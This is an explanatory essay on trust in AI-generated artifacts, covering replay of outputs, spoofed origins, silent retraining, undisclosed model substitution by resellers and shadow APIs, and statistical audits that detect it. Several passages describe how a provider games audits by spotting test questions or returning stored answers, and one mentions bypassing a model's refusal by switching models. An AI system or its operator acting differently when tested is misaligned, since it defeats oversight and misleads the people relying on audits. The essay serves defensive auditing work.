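# Replayed outputs, spoofed origins and silent retraining as threats to trust in AI-generated artifacts

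## What it means to say that an artifact came from a particular model

An artifact is anything an AI model produces that someone keeps or passes on, such as a text, an image, a program or a report. Its provenance is its history: which model made it, from what input, when, and who vouches for this information. People often can't judge an artifact by looking at it. They trust it because it came from a vetted model, meaning a specific version of a model that someone tested and approved for a specific use.

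A report from an untested model can look exactly like a report from a tested one. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that customers who reach a model over a network cannot verify which version answers them, and that differences in accuracy are hard to spot by hand. People who rely on the report may therefore not notice when someone passes off a real output from elsewhere (replay) or forges the evidence of origin (origin spoofing), or when the provider changes the model after approval but keeps its name (silent retraining).

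Medicine already relies on this kind of trust. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,430 AI devices, 1,094 of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Healthcare Dive reported a more recent clearance for a DeepHealth tool that analyzes breast ultrasound images and generates a report with key findings, though the radiologist makes the final decision.

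### The claim in five fields

Imagine a clinic that uses a tool of this sort from an invented vendor. The clinic tested version 3 of the vendor's model and approved it. One morning a report comes back: no suspicious lesion. What the clinic believes about where the report came from is a provenance claim, and it has five fields:

- Output: the report, word for word.
- Input: this patient's images, sent with this request.
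- Model: version 3, as the clinic tested it.
- Time: 10:14 on 4 June.
- Party vouching: the vendor, whose name is on the record.

The claim needs every field. Without the input, an accurate report on a different patient would satisfy it. Without the time, so would this patient's report from last year. The claim must also identify the party vouching for it, so that somebody is answerable if it is false. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) relies on this accountability, since a consumer who catches an author in a false claim can trust that author less from then on, which isn't possible if the claim is anonymous.

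Existing record formats store much of the same information. The logging scheme in *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) records, for every call to a model, the model's identity and configuration, the generation settings, and hashes (short digests) of the prompt, the response and the input files. For anonymous peer review, the scheme removes the timestamps from the public version. The media standard C2PA, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed list of statements to a file. According to Balan and colleagues, the list can include who created the file, how, where and when, and from what source material. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the provenance of an AI system (what model, trained on what data, deployed by whom) from the provenance of its outputs. The clinic needs both, linked together, because documentation of a model doesn't help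 if the report came from something else.

### What counts as the same model

The model field is the hardest to fill in, because a name is not enough to identify the model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) observe in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a hosted model's public name refers to a service that the provider assembles anew for each request, from parts that change on their own schedules.

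A model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training. It also depends on how precisely those numbers are stored. Providers often round the weights to save memory and time, which engineers call quantization, and the rounding can change the model's answers. For this reason, *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) counts two roundings of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, as two distinct systems.

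The system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's message, and it can make a model harder to identify from its outputs. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models from their one-word answers to everyday questions, and found that adding the line "You are a helpful assistant." reduced the success rate by 6 to 9 percentage points. A made-up persona reduced it by 9 to 16 percentage points.

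Sampling settings matter because a language model computes probabilities for the next word and a separate procedure picks one. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats the weights and this procedure as jointly producing the text. The output also depends on the surrounding software, which includes search tools, safety filters, and the code that runs the model on particular hardware. Faults in this software can make it look as if the model itself has got worse. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Anthropic's model Claude, as the company explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Server load can also change the output, because it alters how the software groups requests, and the grouping slightly alters the arithmetic. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct answers to 1,000 identical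 requests, even though it was set to pick the most likely word every time.

Saying that an artifact came from a particular model requires deciding which changes make a different model. If any change does, almost every approval of a model would lapse within hours. OpenAI used to return a code with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. The steadiest of the six, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o that customers take to be frozen, returned 37 different codes, and the most common accounted for only 18.8% of its answers. OpenAI never documented precisely what the code covers, so many of those changes may have had no effect on the text. If only the weights count, however, a vendor could rewrite the system prompt to play down doubtful findings and truthfully say that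 the model had not changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis sensibly include in a configuration any component that may materially affect the behaviour that was evaluated. By that standard, a new prompt or coarser rounding would change the clinic's configuration, but a new server of the same type probably would not. The clinic would do well to list the material components at the time of approval, since the vendor may later dispute which ones count.

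### Four premises, and what breaks them

From "version 3 produced this report" to "we can act on this report" is an inference, and it needs four premises.

1. This output came from this model on this request.
2. The named source is the true one: the vendor really issued the record, and issued it for this report.
3. The model behind the name is still the one that the clinic vetted.
4. The vetting is a good reason to rely on the output.

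Writers in several fields have identified one or another of these. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, express the doubt about what actually ran by refusing to accept that "Output = Program(Input)". Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, finds that the guidance on model risk management takes for granted that the model in production is still the one that passed validation. Ristea and Mavroudis split any claim that a system is safe into two assertions that need separate evidence: that some configuration passed the test, and that the system people now reach is that configuration.

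Replay means presenting a real output or record from one model, request or time as if it belonged to another, so it requires no forgery. It undermines the assumption that an output came from a particular model in response to a particular request. A clinic, for example, might receive a genuine report on another patient's scan, or one that a cheaper, untested model wrote.

Origin spoofing means forging the evidence of who or what made an artifact, or attaching real evidence to the wrong artifact. It attacks the premise that the named source is the true one. For example, an outsider writes a report and puts a counterfeit of the vendor's mark on it, or copies a real mark from one file to another that the vendor never saw. The second case overlaps with replay, since the copied mark is also a real record out of place. A workable rule is to call an attack spoofing if the evidence misstates who made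 the artifact, and replay if the evidence correctly describes a different occasion. Some attacks will be both, and then the clinic has to check both premises.

Silent retraining means changing a model's weights without telling the people who rely on it, while its name stays the same. The vendor's own model may have written the report from the right images, and the vendor's mark may be real, but the clinic tested weights that are no longer in use. Behavioural drift is a broader term for any change over time in how a named model answers the same inputs, whatever the cause. A new system prompt produces drift without retraining, and retraining may change answers elsewhere while leaving every answer on the clinic's test cases the same.

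Proof of origin doesn't show that the vetting was any good. Healthcare Dive reports that DeepHealth studied its tool with 16 radiologists and has not yet published the full results. Whether that is enough is a question for medicine and statistics, and even perfect proof of origin wouldn't help to answer it. A false claim of origin also doesn't make a report wrong. The untested model may have read the scan correctly, but the clinic has lost its reason for thinking so.

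A shadow model is an unvetted model whose outputs someone presents as those of a vetted model. Nagaraj uses the term in much this way when describing a firm that reports on one model to its validators while serving customers from another. The term has an older meaning in research on privacy attacks, where a shadow model is an imitation that an attacker trains to learn how the target model behaves on data it has and hasn't seen in training. That kind of shadow model isn't used to deceive anyone about where an output came from. *Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* (2026) uses "shadow AI" for employees' use of AI tools that their company has not approved. Those employees may well produce artifacts of unknown origin, but the term describes a breach of company policy and applies even when they disclose which tool they used.

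### Three cases near the borders

For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three changes to the product around the model. The weights had not changed, though the decline looked like silent retraining. One change, on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Another, on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter. By Anthropic's own account, this hurt the quality of the code, and the company withdrew the instruction four days later. The distinction between these changes and retraining would have mattered little to a firm that had vetted the whole product in February, because by April it was using something it had not tested. The sycophantic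 version of GPT-4o in April 2025 is a clearer example of silent retraining. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a training update that OpenAI did not announce and rolled back within four days, while the name "GPT-4o" stayed the same. There is no sign of bad intent in this case, and the definition of silent retraining doesn't require any.

A second distinction is between retraining and substitution. An endpoint is the network address at which a provider offers a named model, and Parikh found one that offered Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Gemma 4, a different company's model. When asked, it identified itself as Gemma 4, and its bills matched Gemma 4's way of counting text. A customer who had used the real Maverick elsewhere might wrongly conclude that someone had retrained it. The answers were real outputs of one model under another model's name, so this was replay with a shadow model, whether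 the provider did it deliberately or through a configuration error.

The imaginary clinic could face retraining and replay together. Each month it sends the vendor the same ten old scans and compares the answers with those it recorded during vetting. The vendor retrains the model but returns the old version's stored answers for these ten scans. The answers match perfectly, so the clinic doesn't learn that the model is no longer the one it vetted. It would have a chance of noticing only if it sent scans that the vendor had not seen before and couldn't recognise as a test.

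### Hashes, signatures, nonces and attestation

A hash is a short digest of a file that changes if any part of the file changes, so it can identify an output, an input or a set of weights far more precisely than a name can. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) lists both a tag and a digest for each model in its experiments, and notes that the tag can move to new weights while the digest identifies the weights themselves. However, the researchers collected one model's answers in April and looked up its digest on 31 July, so, as the paper acknowledges, the digest does not establish which weights gave those answers. A hash is also reliable only if its record is secure, since an attacker who can replace both the file and the unsigned record of its hash will get a perfect match (*Modelstamp*, 2026). Nor does a hash of the weights show how they were produced. Nobody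 can repeat a training run bit for bit, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, so nobody can confirm from the hash that the training went as described.

A digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key computes from a message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Balan and colleagues give the usual standard of security: even someone who has collected many signed messages should find it infeasible to produce a valid signature on a new one. This prevents an attacker from swapping both the file and its hash undetected, because the attacker can't sign the new record. The signature also identifies the party vouching for the record. A simpler method has both sides share one secret key, but then, as *Modelstamp* notes, anyone with the key can produce valid evidence. If the clinic and the vendor disputed a report,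 neither could show an outsider which of them had made the record. Neither method guarantees that the message is true. A vendor can sign the sentence "version 3 wrote this" for a report that version 3 had no part in writing. In an example from *Witnessd* (2026), Alice's signature on a document proves that she has the key and stands behind the content, but doesn't show whether a language model wrote it. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) likewise notes that a valid signature on a production history does not establish that the history is true or complete.

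Old signatures also remain valid, so old records can be replayed. The usual remedy is for the clinic to send a nonce, a fresh random number, with its request, and for the vendor's signature to cover both the nonce and the answer. A record from last month would then have the wrong number, or none. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signed records of calls to language models, encourages nonces and suggests combining them with limits on how old an answer may be. But a nonce only shows that the signature is new, and a dishonest vendor could sign an old report again with the new number.

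Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software and model it has loaded. It normally comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor isolated even from the machine's owner. Of the four tools, it provides the most information about the model field. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that commits to its weights and configuration when the system starts, so that any later change produces a different statement. The clinic still has to compare the statement with what it recorded at approval, because the hardware has no information about what anyone tested. Nagaraj lists the conditions for the guarantee to hold: the chip works correctly and its key has not leaked, the customer rejects unsigned answers, and nobody alters the answer after it leaves the isolated part. Nagaraj considers the last condition the most likely to fail in practice. For example, a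 vendor could run version 3 exactly as approved and then rewrite its report before delivering it.

### When origin matters

Some artifacts can be verified without knowing which model produced them. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks it step by step. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem holds, no matter who or what wrote it. The proof is still valid if it is an old one returned for a new request. A forged signature might wrong someone by crediting another party, but it wouldn't make the theorem false. A person only has to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the intended theorem. Cryptographers have extended the idea to ordinary computation. Allen and colleagues describe proofs that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, which typically take far less computation to check than the calculation takes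 to repeat.

A buyer can partly check a program without knowing its origin by running it on test cases. But the tests cover only some inputs, and for the rest the buyer has to consider who wrote it. Balan and colleagues accept that informal uses of generative AI can do without a verifiable chain of origin, and they reserve the strongest assurance for security-critical and commercial settings.

Origin matters most for advice that the reader can't check. The clinic's report is partly advice of this kind, even though the radiologist can look at the images herself. DeepHealth told the FDA that its product cut reading time by 37% and raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers catch, by 8%. A radiologist who redid all of the tool's work would presumably save little time, so some of the benefit comes from not checking. The gain in sensitivity comes from cancers that radiologists miss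 on their own, and these are the cases where their own check is weakest. The patient is even less able to check the report. She may not get the images and almost certainly lacks the training to read them, so nearly all of her reason to believe the report is that a tested model is supposed to have produced it under a doctor's supervision.

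## Presenting an unvetted model's output as an approved model's

Customers often don't deal directly with the company that trained a model. Their software sends a request over an API, the interface through which one program calls another, and a reseller or hosting firm may pass it on. Anyone who handles the request can return something other than a fresh output of the vetted model. The customer's own staff can also make a substitution when they pass the result to somebody else.

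### Who does it, and what they gain

In full substitution, every request goes to another model. The most obvious attacker is a seller who advertises an expensive model and runs a cheap one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, another company's model, or a version with extra training. But the user can also be the attacker. Suppose a hospital allows only one approved model, and a contractor writes discharge letters with a banned one and files them under the approved model's name. If he chose the banned model because the approved one had refused his request, he has avoided the approved model's safety filters, and the letter looks as if it had passed them.

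In partial substitution, a provider sends only some of the requests to a substitute model, saving less money in order to be harder to catch. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that substitutes less whenever the incoming questions look like an audit. They also describe a fairly innocent version, in which a provider under heavy load passes some requests to a less busy variant of the model.

A provider that expects an audit can send the test questions to the approved model and everyone else's requests to a cheaper substitute. The imaginary vendor did something similar with its stored answers to the clinic's ten old scans. Passing the audit may be worth more to the provider than the money it saves on any one customer. Test questions aren't hard to recognise. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) trained a simple text classifier that caught 98% of the test questions from four common families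 and mistook only 1% of real users' requests for tests.

An attacker can also reuse an old, valid record for a new request, without using a second model. For example, a software supplier's contract might require an approved model to review every release for security flaws. The supplier could attach the clean review of its March release to the June release. This would save the small price of one review and avoid revealing any flaws the model would have found in June, which could be serious. A check on the model's identity would succeed because the approved model did write the review, but it wrote it earlier and for a different release.

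### The economics of substitution

Suppose the vetted model costs 10 units per request and the substitute costs 1. Using the substitute for every request saves 90%. Using it for 20% of requests lowers the average cost to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 units, which saves 18%, and the vetted model still answers the other 80%.

That gain can be large relative to a reseller's profit. If the reseller charges 11 units, honest service earns 1 unit per request, and substituting a fifth of the requests raises this to an average of 2.8. If the reseller charges only 9 to undercut the official price, it loses 1 unit on every honest request, and the same substitution turns the loss into an average profit of 0.8. A steep discount is therefore a reason to ask how the reseller makes money, although there are honest explanations, such as bulk rates.

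A seller who substitutes a cheaper model for only some answers can reduce the evidence of substitution by more than the saving. Many statistical tests compare a batch of the endpoint's answers with a batch from the real model. If the substitute writes a share *s* of the answers, the difference between the two distributions is proportional to *s*, and a common measure that squares the difference is proportional to *s*². At 20% substitution, the seller keeps a fifth of the largest possible saving, while the squared measure falls to a twenty-fifth of its value under full substitution. Auditors can do better if single answers reveal the substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents an audit called IRIS, which needs a number of queries roughly inversely proportional to the share, so 20% substitution takes about five times as many queries as full substitution.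 Among pairs of commercial models that differed enough for the method to work, IRIS detected a 30% share in 85% of trials on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

A seller can also save more than 18% by choosing which requests to send to a cheaper model. Language model APIs generally keep no memory between calls, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time, and late turns cost more than early ones. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input. A reseller that used the advertised model for the first four turns and a cheaper one for the rest would save 52 to 61% of the bill. The customer would get the real model at the start, when she is probably most attentive to quality. The substitute is also harder to detect after the switch because it imitates the style of the earlier turns. A classifier detected a DeepSeek model in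 place of Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when the DeepSeek model had written the whole conversation, but only 72% of the time when it had taken over partway through.

### The audit of shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on paid services. It defines a shadow API as a third-party service that sells indirect access to a company's model, including in regions where the company doesn't offer it, and doesn't document where the requests go. Some of these services may use the company's real model, so a shadow API doesn't necessarily involve a shadow model. Researchers use shadow APIs because official access is expensive or, in countries such as China and Russia, unavailable for some models.

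To find the services, Zhang and colleagues started with the papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those called a language model over an API. Twenty-one of the 92 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those APIs' network addresses, collected new addresses from the code they found, and repeated this until no more turned up. They ended with 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been peer-reviewed and accepted. The 187 papers don't show how common the practice is, because the search followed the services from one project to the next. Twenty-one out of 92 is a better guide, at least for those two conferences.

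Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. The researchers tested three services, which they call A, E and H, because these were popular and publicly accessible and offered all the models of interest. Between September and December 2025, they sent the same questions, with the same settings, to eight models at each service (24 endpoints in total) and to the official endpoints.

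They first checked fingerprints, the patterns in a model's answers that can identify it. Their tool, LLMmap, sends a set of questions and picks the known model whose answers are closest. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), it picked a different model from the one being sold. Another three matched the right model but at an unusually large distance.

| Sold as | Closest match | Service | How the match relates to the model on sale |
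|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E | Small open-weight model, another company |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H | Small open-weight model, another company |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H | Small open-weight model, another company |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A | Larger model, same company |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H | Larger model, same company |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E | Newer model, same company |
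| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H | Same company, without extended reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A | Earlier version, same company |

Only four of the 11 failures fit the pattern of an expensive model replaced by a small, cheap one. Four others matched a larger or newer model from the same company, which a motive of saving money does not easily explain. Service A could afford this in one case because it charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The DeepSeek failures are also ambiguous. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner were by then two modes of a single model, without and with extended reasoning. The two services may therefore have run the right weights with the reasoning switched off. DeepSeek itself had offered the earlier version, V3-0324, as deepseek-chat until August 2025.

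Customers could get much less accurate answers whether or not an endpoint's fingerprint matched. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, service A's version of DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 38.89 percentage points below the official one. The worst results came from endpoints whose fingerprints matched. On MedQA, which uses US medical licensing exam questions, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoint got 83.82% right, while the three shadow endpoints averaged about 37%. On a legal reasoning test, the shadow endpoints scored 40 to 43 points below Google's.

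Zhang and colleagues guess that the services ran the real Gemini 2.5 Flash but reduced how much reasoning it could do. The three services agreed with Google's answers on almost the same share of the medical questions (49.57% to 49.65%), which would make sense if they all bought from one supplier or had the same fault.

Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no relation between a service's price, relative to the official one, and how much accuracy the customer lost. They say this refutes the idea that more expensive services are more faithful. That claim is too strong for 24 data points, but the result does leave buyers without evidence that price indicates quality.

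### What a failed fingerprint proves

To measure LLMmap's error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three genuine and three running substitute models. The tool wrongly flagged the genuine endpoints in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 failures. Real services may be harder to judge, however, because their operators may add hidden instructions or run models missing from the tool's reference list.

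A failed fingerprint is better evidence that a service differs from the official endpoint than of which model it runs. The GPT-5 endpoints at services A and E most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a model with about nine billion weights, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025. A model that small almost certainly couldn't do this. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B, which is of similar size, it scored 3.33% on the same exam. The match was also loose, with distances of 20.88 and 23.50, compared with 13.14 between the official endpoint and its own reference. The services may have sent only some requests to GPT-5, or they may have run something that wasn't among the reference models.

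Tian found that a model's answers change over a long conversation, so an honest provider may fail an audit that compares them with answers from fresh conversations. With questions that asked for random numbers, Claude Sonnet failed in 28% of long sessions and Gemma-3-27B failed in all of them. The problem probably doesn't affect the shadow API audit, which used a short set of standard questions, but it would matter to a customer who ran such a test in the middle of her own work.

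Passing the fingerprint check also doesn't prove that a service is faithful. Service A's Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoint passed it, and on AIME 2025 the endpoint also passed a separate statistical test of whether its answers and Google's came from the same distribution. Yet it scored 40 points below Google's endpoint on that exam. Zhang and colleagues call it a "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model and the fingerprint points to another, but they add that this doesn't establish the operator's intent. A reseller may have bought from a supplier who deceived it.

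Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a similarly mixed market in a separate audit, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They tested ten commercial gateways, which offer several companies' models through one account, and classified each answer separately, 275 per model, rather than giving one verdict per endpoint. On OpenAI's own endpoint, the classifier recognised 97% of GPT-5's answers. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, five came within about eight percentage points of that figure, and the other four had 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. Substituting another model on half the requests would produce roughly the 48% figure, but a gateway could also produce it by altering every request in a way that made the answers harder to recognise.

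The gateways' bills did not indicate which model had answered. For GPT-4o, the classifier recognised 47% of one gateway's answers, the lowest share of any gateway, yet that gateway charged exactly what its published prices implied. Another gateway overcharged by 62.8%, although the classifier recognised 90% of its answers.

### Whether compressed weights count as another model

Compressing a model by rounding its weights more coarsely also saves money, because storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory the weights need. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed compressed copy as a form of substitution, and it is hard to detect. They trained text classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four models from those of their compressed copies, and accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier distinguished different companies' models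 about 98% of the time.

IRIS, which prompts models for random numbers and strings, is far more sensitive. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared the same model at different providers, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to rounding and differences in low-level code. It seems unlikely that so many pairs involved cheating. Because IRIS also picks up ordinary differences between hosts, an alarm is a reason to ask the provider for an explanation before accusing it.

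The text classifiers' failure doesn't show that compression is harmless, because they were looking for differences in how the models wrote when answering general chat questions. A compressed version of the clinic's tool might write reports in the same style and miss more lesions. It is safer to treat a compressed copy as unvetted until someone has repeated the approval tests on it. Repeating them takes much less work than vetting a new model because the tests already exist. If the copy passes, the clinic can add it to the approval. A provider that publishes the precision it uses isn't deceiving anyone, but a customer who approved the full-precision version still has to test the compressed one.

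### When the company announces the switch

Companies sometimes say openly that one model will answer in place of another. DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026 and announced that, from 14 September, all requests for its older flagship, V4 Pro, would go to the new model at the new model's price until V4.1 Pro was ready. The company dropped the plan the next day, citing "user demand" for V4 Pro in its change log. It did retire V4 Flash and an experimental vision model, and requests under their names go to V4.1 Flash for now.

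The planned switch would not have been a case of replay by DeepSeek, because the company told customers which model would answer and would have charged them that model's price. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost 27 yuan from V4 Pro at peak hours and 8 yuan from V4.1 Flash. If DeepSeek had switched the models silently and kept the old price, customers would have overpaid by 19 yuan per million tokens.

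Disclosure only helps the people it reaches, though. Suppose a firm vetted V4 Flash, and its software still requests "deepseek-v4-flash" and stores that name with every report it sells. Since September, its records have named a retired model. The firm's clients, who have no reason to read DeepSeek's announcements, receive V4.1 Flash's work as V4 Flash's. DeepSeek was open about the change, and the firm may not have noticed it, but the clients are still relying on a shadow model. V4.1 Flash's better benchmark scores don't solve this, because the firm never tested that model for its own use.

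Announcements can also mislead people who read them later. DeepSeek's original notice was still online after 13 November, and its plan for V4 Pro had not been changed. An investigator who relied on the notice alone would conclude that reports from late September labelled V4 Pro had come from V4.1 Flash, but the change log contradicts this.

Fallback is a related practice in which a provider uses a second model only in certain cases, such as when the first is overloaded or a safety filter stops a request. If the provider says only that this may happen, the customer is in much the same position as a victim of partial substitution, because she knows that some of her answers came from the second model but not which ones. She needs a label on each answer naming the model that produced it, and software that keeps the label. Alternatively, she can vet both models at the start, so that it matters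 much less which one answered.

### What researchers and courts lose

A study that reaches a model through an unverified endpoint may report on the wrong model, which can make the intended model look more or less safe than it is. Zhang and colleagues used standard attacks that disguise harmful requests to test how readily the endpoints complied. Under one attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the shadow endpoints scored about 0.67. A researcher who used them would have reported that the model was safer than it is. Under another attack, service A's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, twice the official 0.02, but both scores are too small for the doubling to mean much.

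Zhang and colleagues estimate that repeating the experiments in 30% of the 187 papers would directly cost \$115,000 to \$140,000, mostly for researchers' time. The 30% is an assumption they chose for illustration. The sum is small for a whole field. The harder problem is that nobody knows which papers need repeating, and other researchers have already built on them. The work associated with the most popular service alone has more than 5,900 citations. Four of the 17 services have closed, so nobody can test their endpoints now. Zhang and colleagues recommend that authors record the address, model version, date and price tier, repeat a few identity checks throughout a study, and publish the raw answers so others can examine them later.

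US federal courts judge authenticity one record at a time. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers a record to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim. For machine output, one accepted method is to describe the process or system and show that it gives accurate results. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify this in writing.

Suppose a patient sues the imaginary clinic over a missed cancer, and the clinic offers the tool's report to show that it had no warning. The clinic's evidence that the tool is accurate comes from tests of version 3. If another model wrote the report, those tests were run on the wrong system. If the vendor sent a random 20% of requests to other models, there is an 80% chance that version 3 wrote this report. That may be enough for the judge to admit it, since the threshold for admission is low, but the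 patient's lawyer can tell the jury that there is a one-in-five chance that it came from a model the clinic never tested. Testing the endpoint again during the trial won't show which model wrote the report, because the vendor may have changed the endpoint since, so the clinic has to rely on whatever it recorded when the report arrived.

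## Testing from outside which model an endpoint runs

A customer who suspects substitution usually has only the endpoint's answers as evidence. A single answer is seldom enough, because one model can answer the same question in many ways and two models can give the same answer. Over many answers, though, models differ in how often they use particular words. An auditor can therefore compare a large number of the endpoint's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model, which she can run on her own hardware if the developer has published the weights.

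### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a two-sample test, a standard statistical test of whether two samples came from the same distribution. Before that, outside auditors mostly checked an endpoint's scores on benchmarks of short questions, often with the model set to always pick the most likely word. That setting hides changes in how often the model picks less likely words, and short questions cover little of what a customer does if she uses the model for long reports or code.

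In the two-sample test, the auditor picks prompts that resemble her own use and sends each one several times to the endpoint and to the trusted copy, with the same settings. She then needs to measure how far apart the two sets of answers are. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar the answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Let *k*(*a*, *b*) be the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. If *p* and *p*′ are different answers from the trusted copy, and *q* and *q*′ are different answers from the endpoint, then

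MMD = average *k*(*p*, *p*′) + average *k*(*q*, *q*′) − 2 × average *k*(*p*, *q*).

When both sets come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the sets as within them, so the terms cancel and the MMD is close to zero.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour", and *k* is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "blue" 70% of the time and "green" 30% of the time, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the endpoint, and also 0.5 for one answer from each. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

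Exact matching works well when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare which tool a model chooses for a task, and the MMD is then the squared distance between two tables of frequencies. Long answers almost never match word for word, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. This count is quick to compute and works with small samples, but it can miss some differences between models altogether.

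An MMD above zero doesn't prove that the endpoint runs a different model, because two samples from the same model also differ by chance. To estimate how much, the auditor pools all the answers and repeatedly shuffles them, each time splitting them into two sets of the original sizes and recomputing the MMD. If the endpoint runs the trusted model, the original split is as arbitrary as any shuffle, so its MMD should be similar to the others. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.012. An auditor who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would then conclude that the endpoint differs from the trusted copy.

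Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the chance that it flags an endpoint that really differs, by running it on models they had altered themselves. Its median power was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The test also had a more than 50% chance of detecting a single round of extra training on about 1,000 examples, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

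### Differences that aren't substitution

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both versions. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than \$1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this, and the code and a large set of the answers are public.

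A failed test shows that an endpoint's answers have a different distribution from the reference answers, which can happen for several reasons. The answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. But examples in the paper suggest that Perplexity's answers were less varied than they should have been, which different sampling settings could cause even if the model were the same. A large distance also doesn't always mean worse performance. On a set of programming tasks, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracies.

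Trivial differences in format can also cause a test to flag an endpoint. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

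Zhu and colleagues' own test is less sensitive to such accidents and harder for a provider to recognise. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user questions to the endpoint, once each, and has the trusted copy answer each question 100 times. She scores every answer by how high its words rank in the trusted copy's lists of likely next words, then notes the position of the endpoint's answer among the 100 others. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any position, so the 100 positions should be spread evenly. If they bunch together, the endpoint is probably running a different model, or running the same one differently.

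The test is good at detecting a hidden system prompt that switches off a model's safety training, and fairly good at detecting heavy compression. Zhu and colleagues averaged its power over shares of substituted answers from 0 to 100%. For three models compressed to 4 bits, the averages were 39%, 59% and 64%. For 8-bit versions they were only 5 to 13%, which is little better than flagging endpoints at random, since the test allows 5% false alarms.

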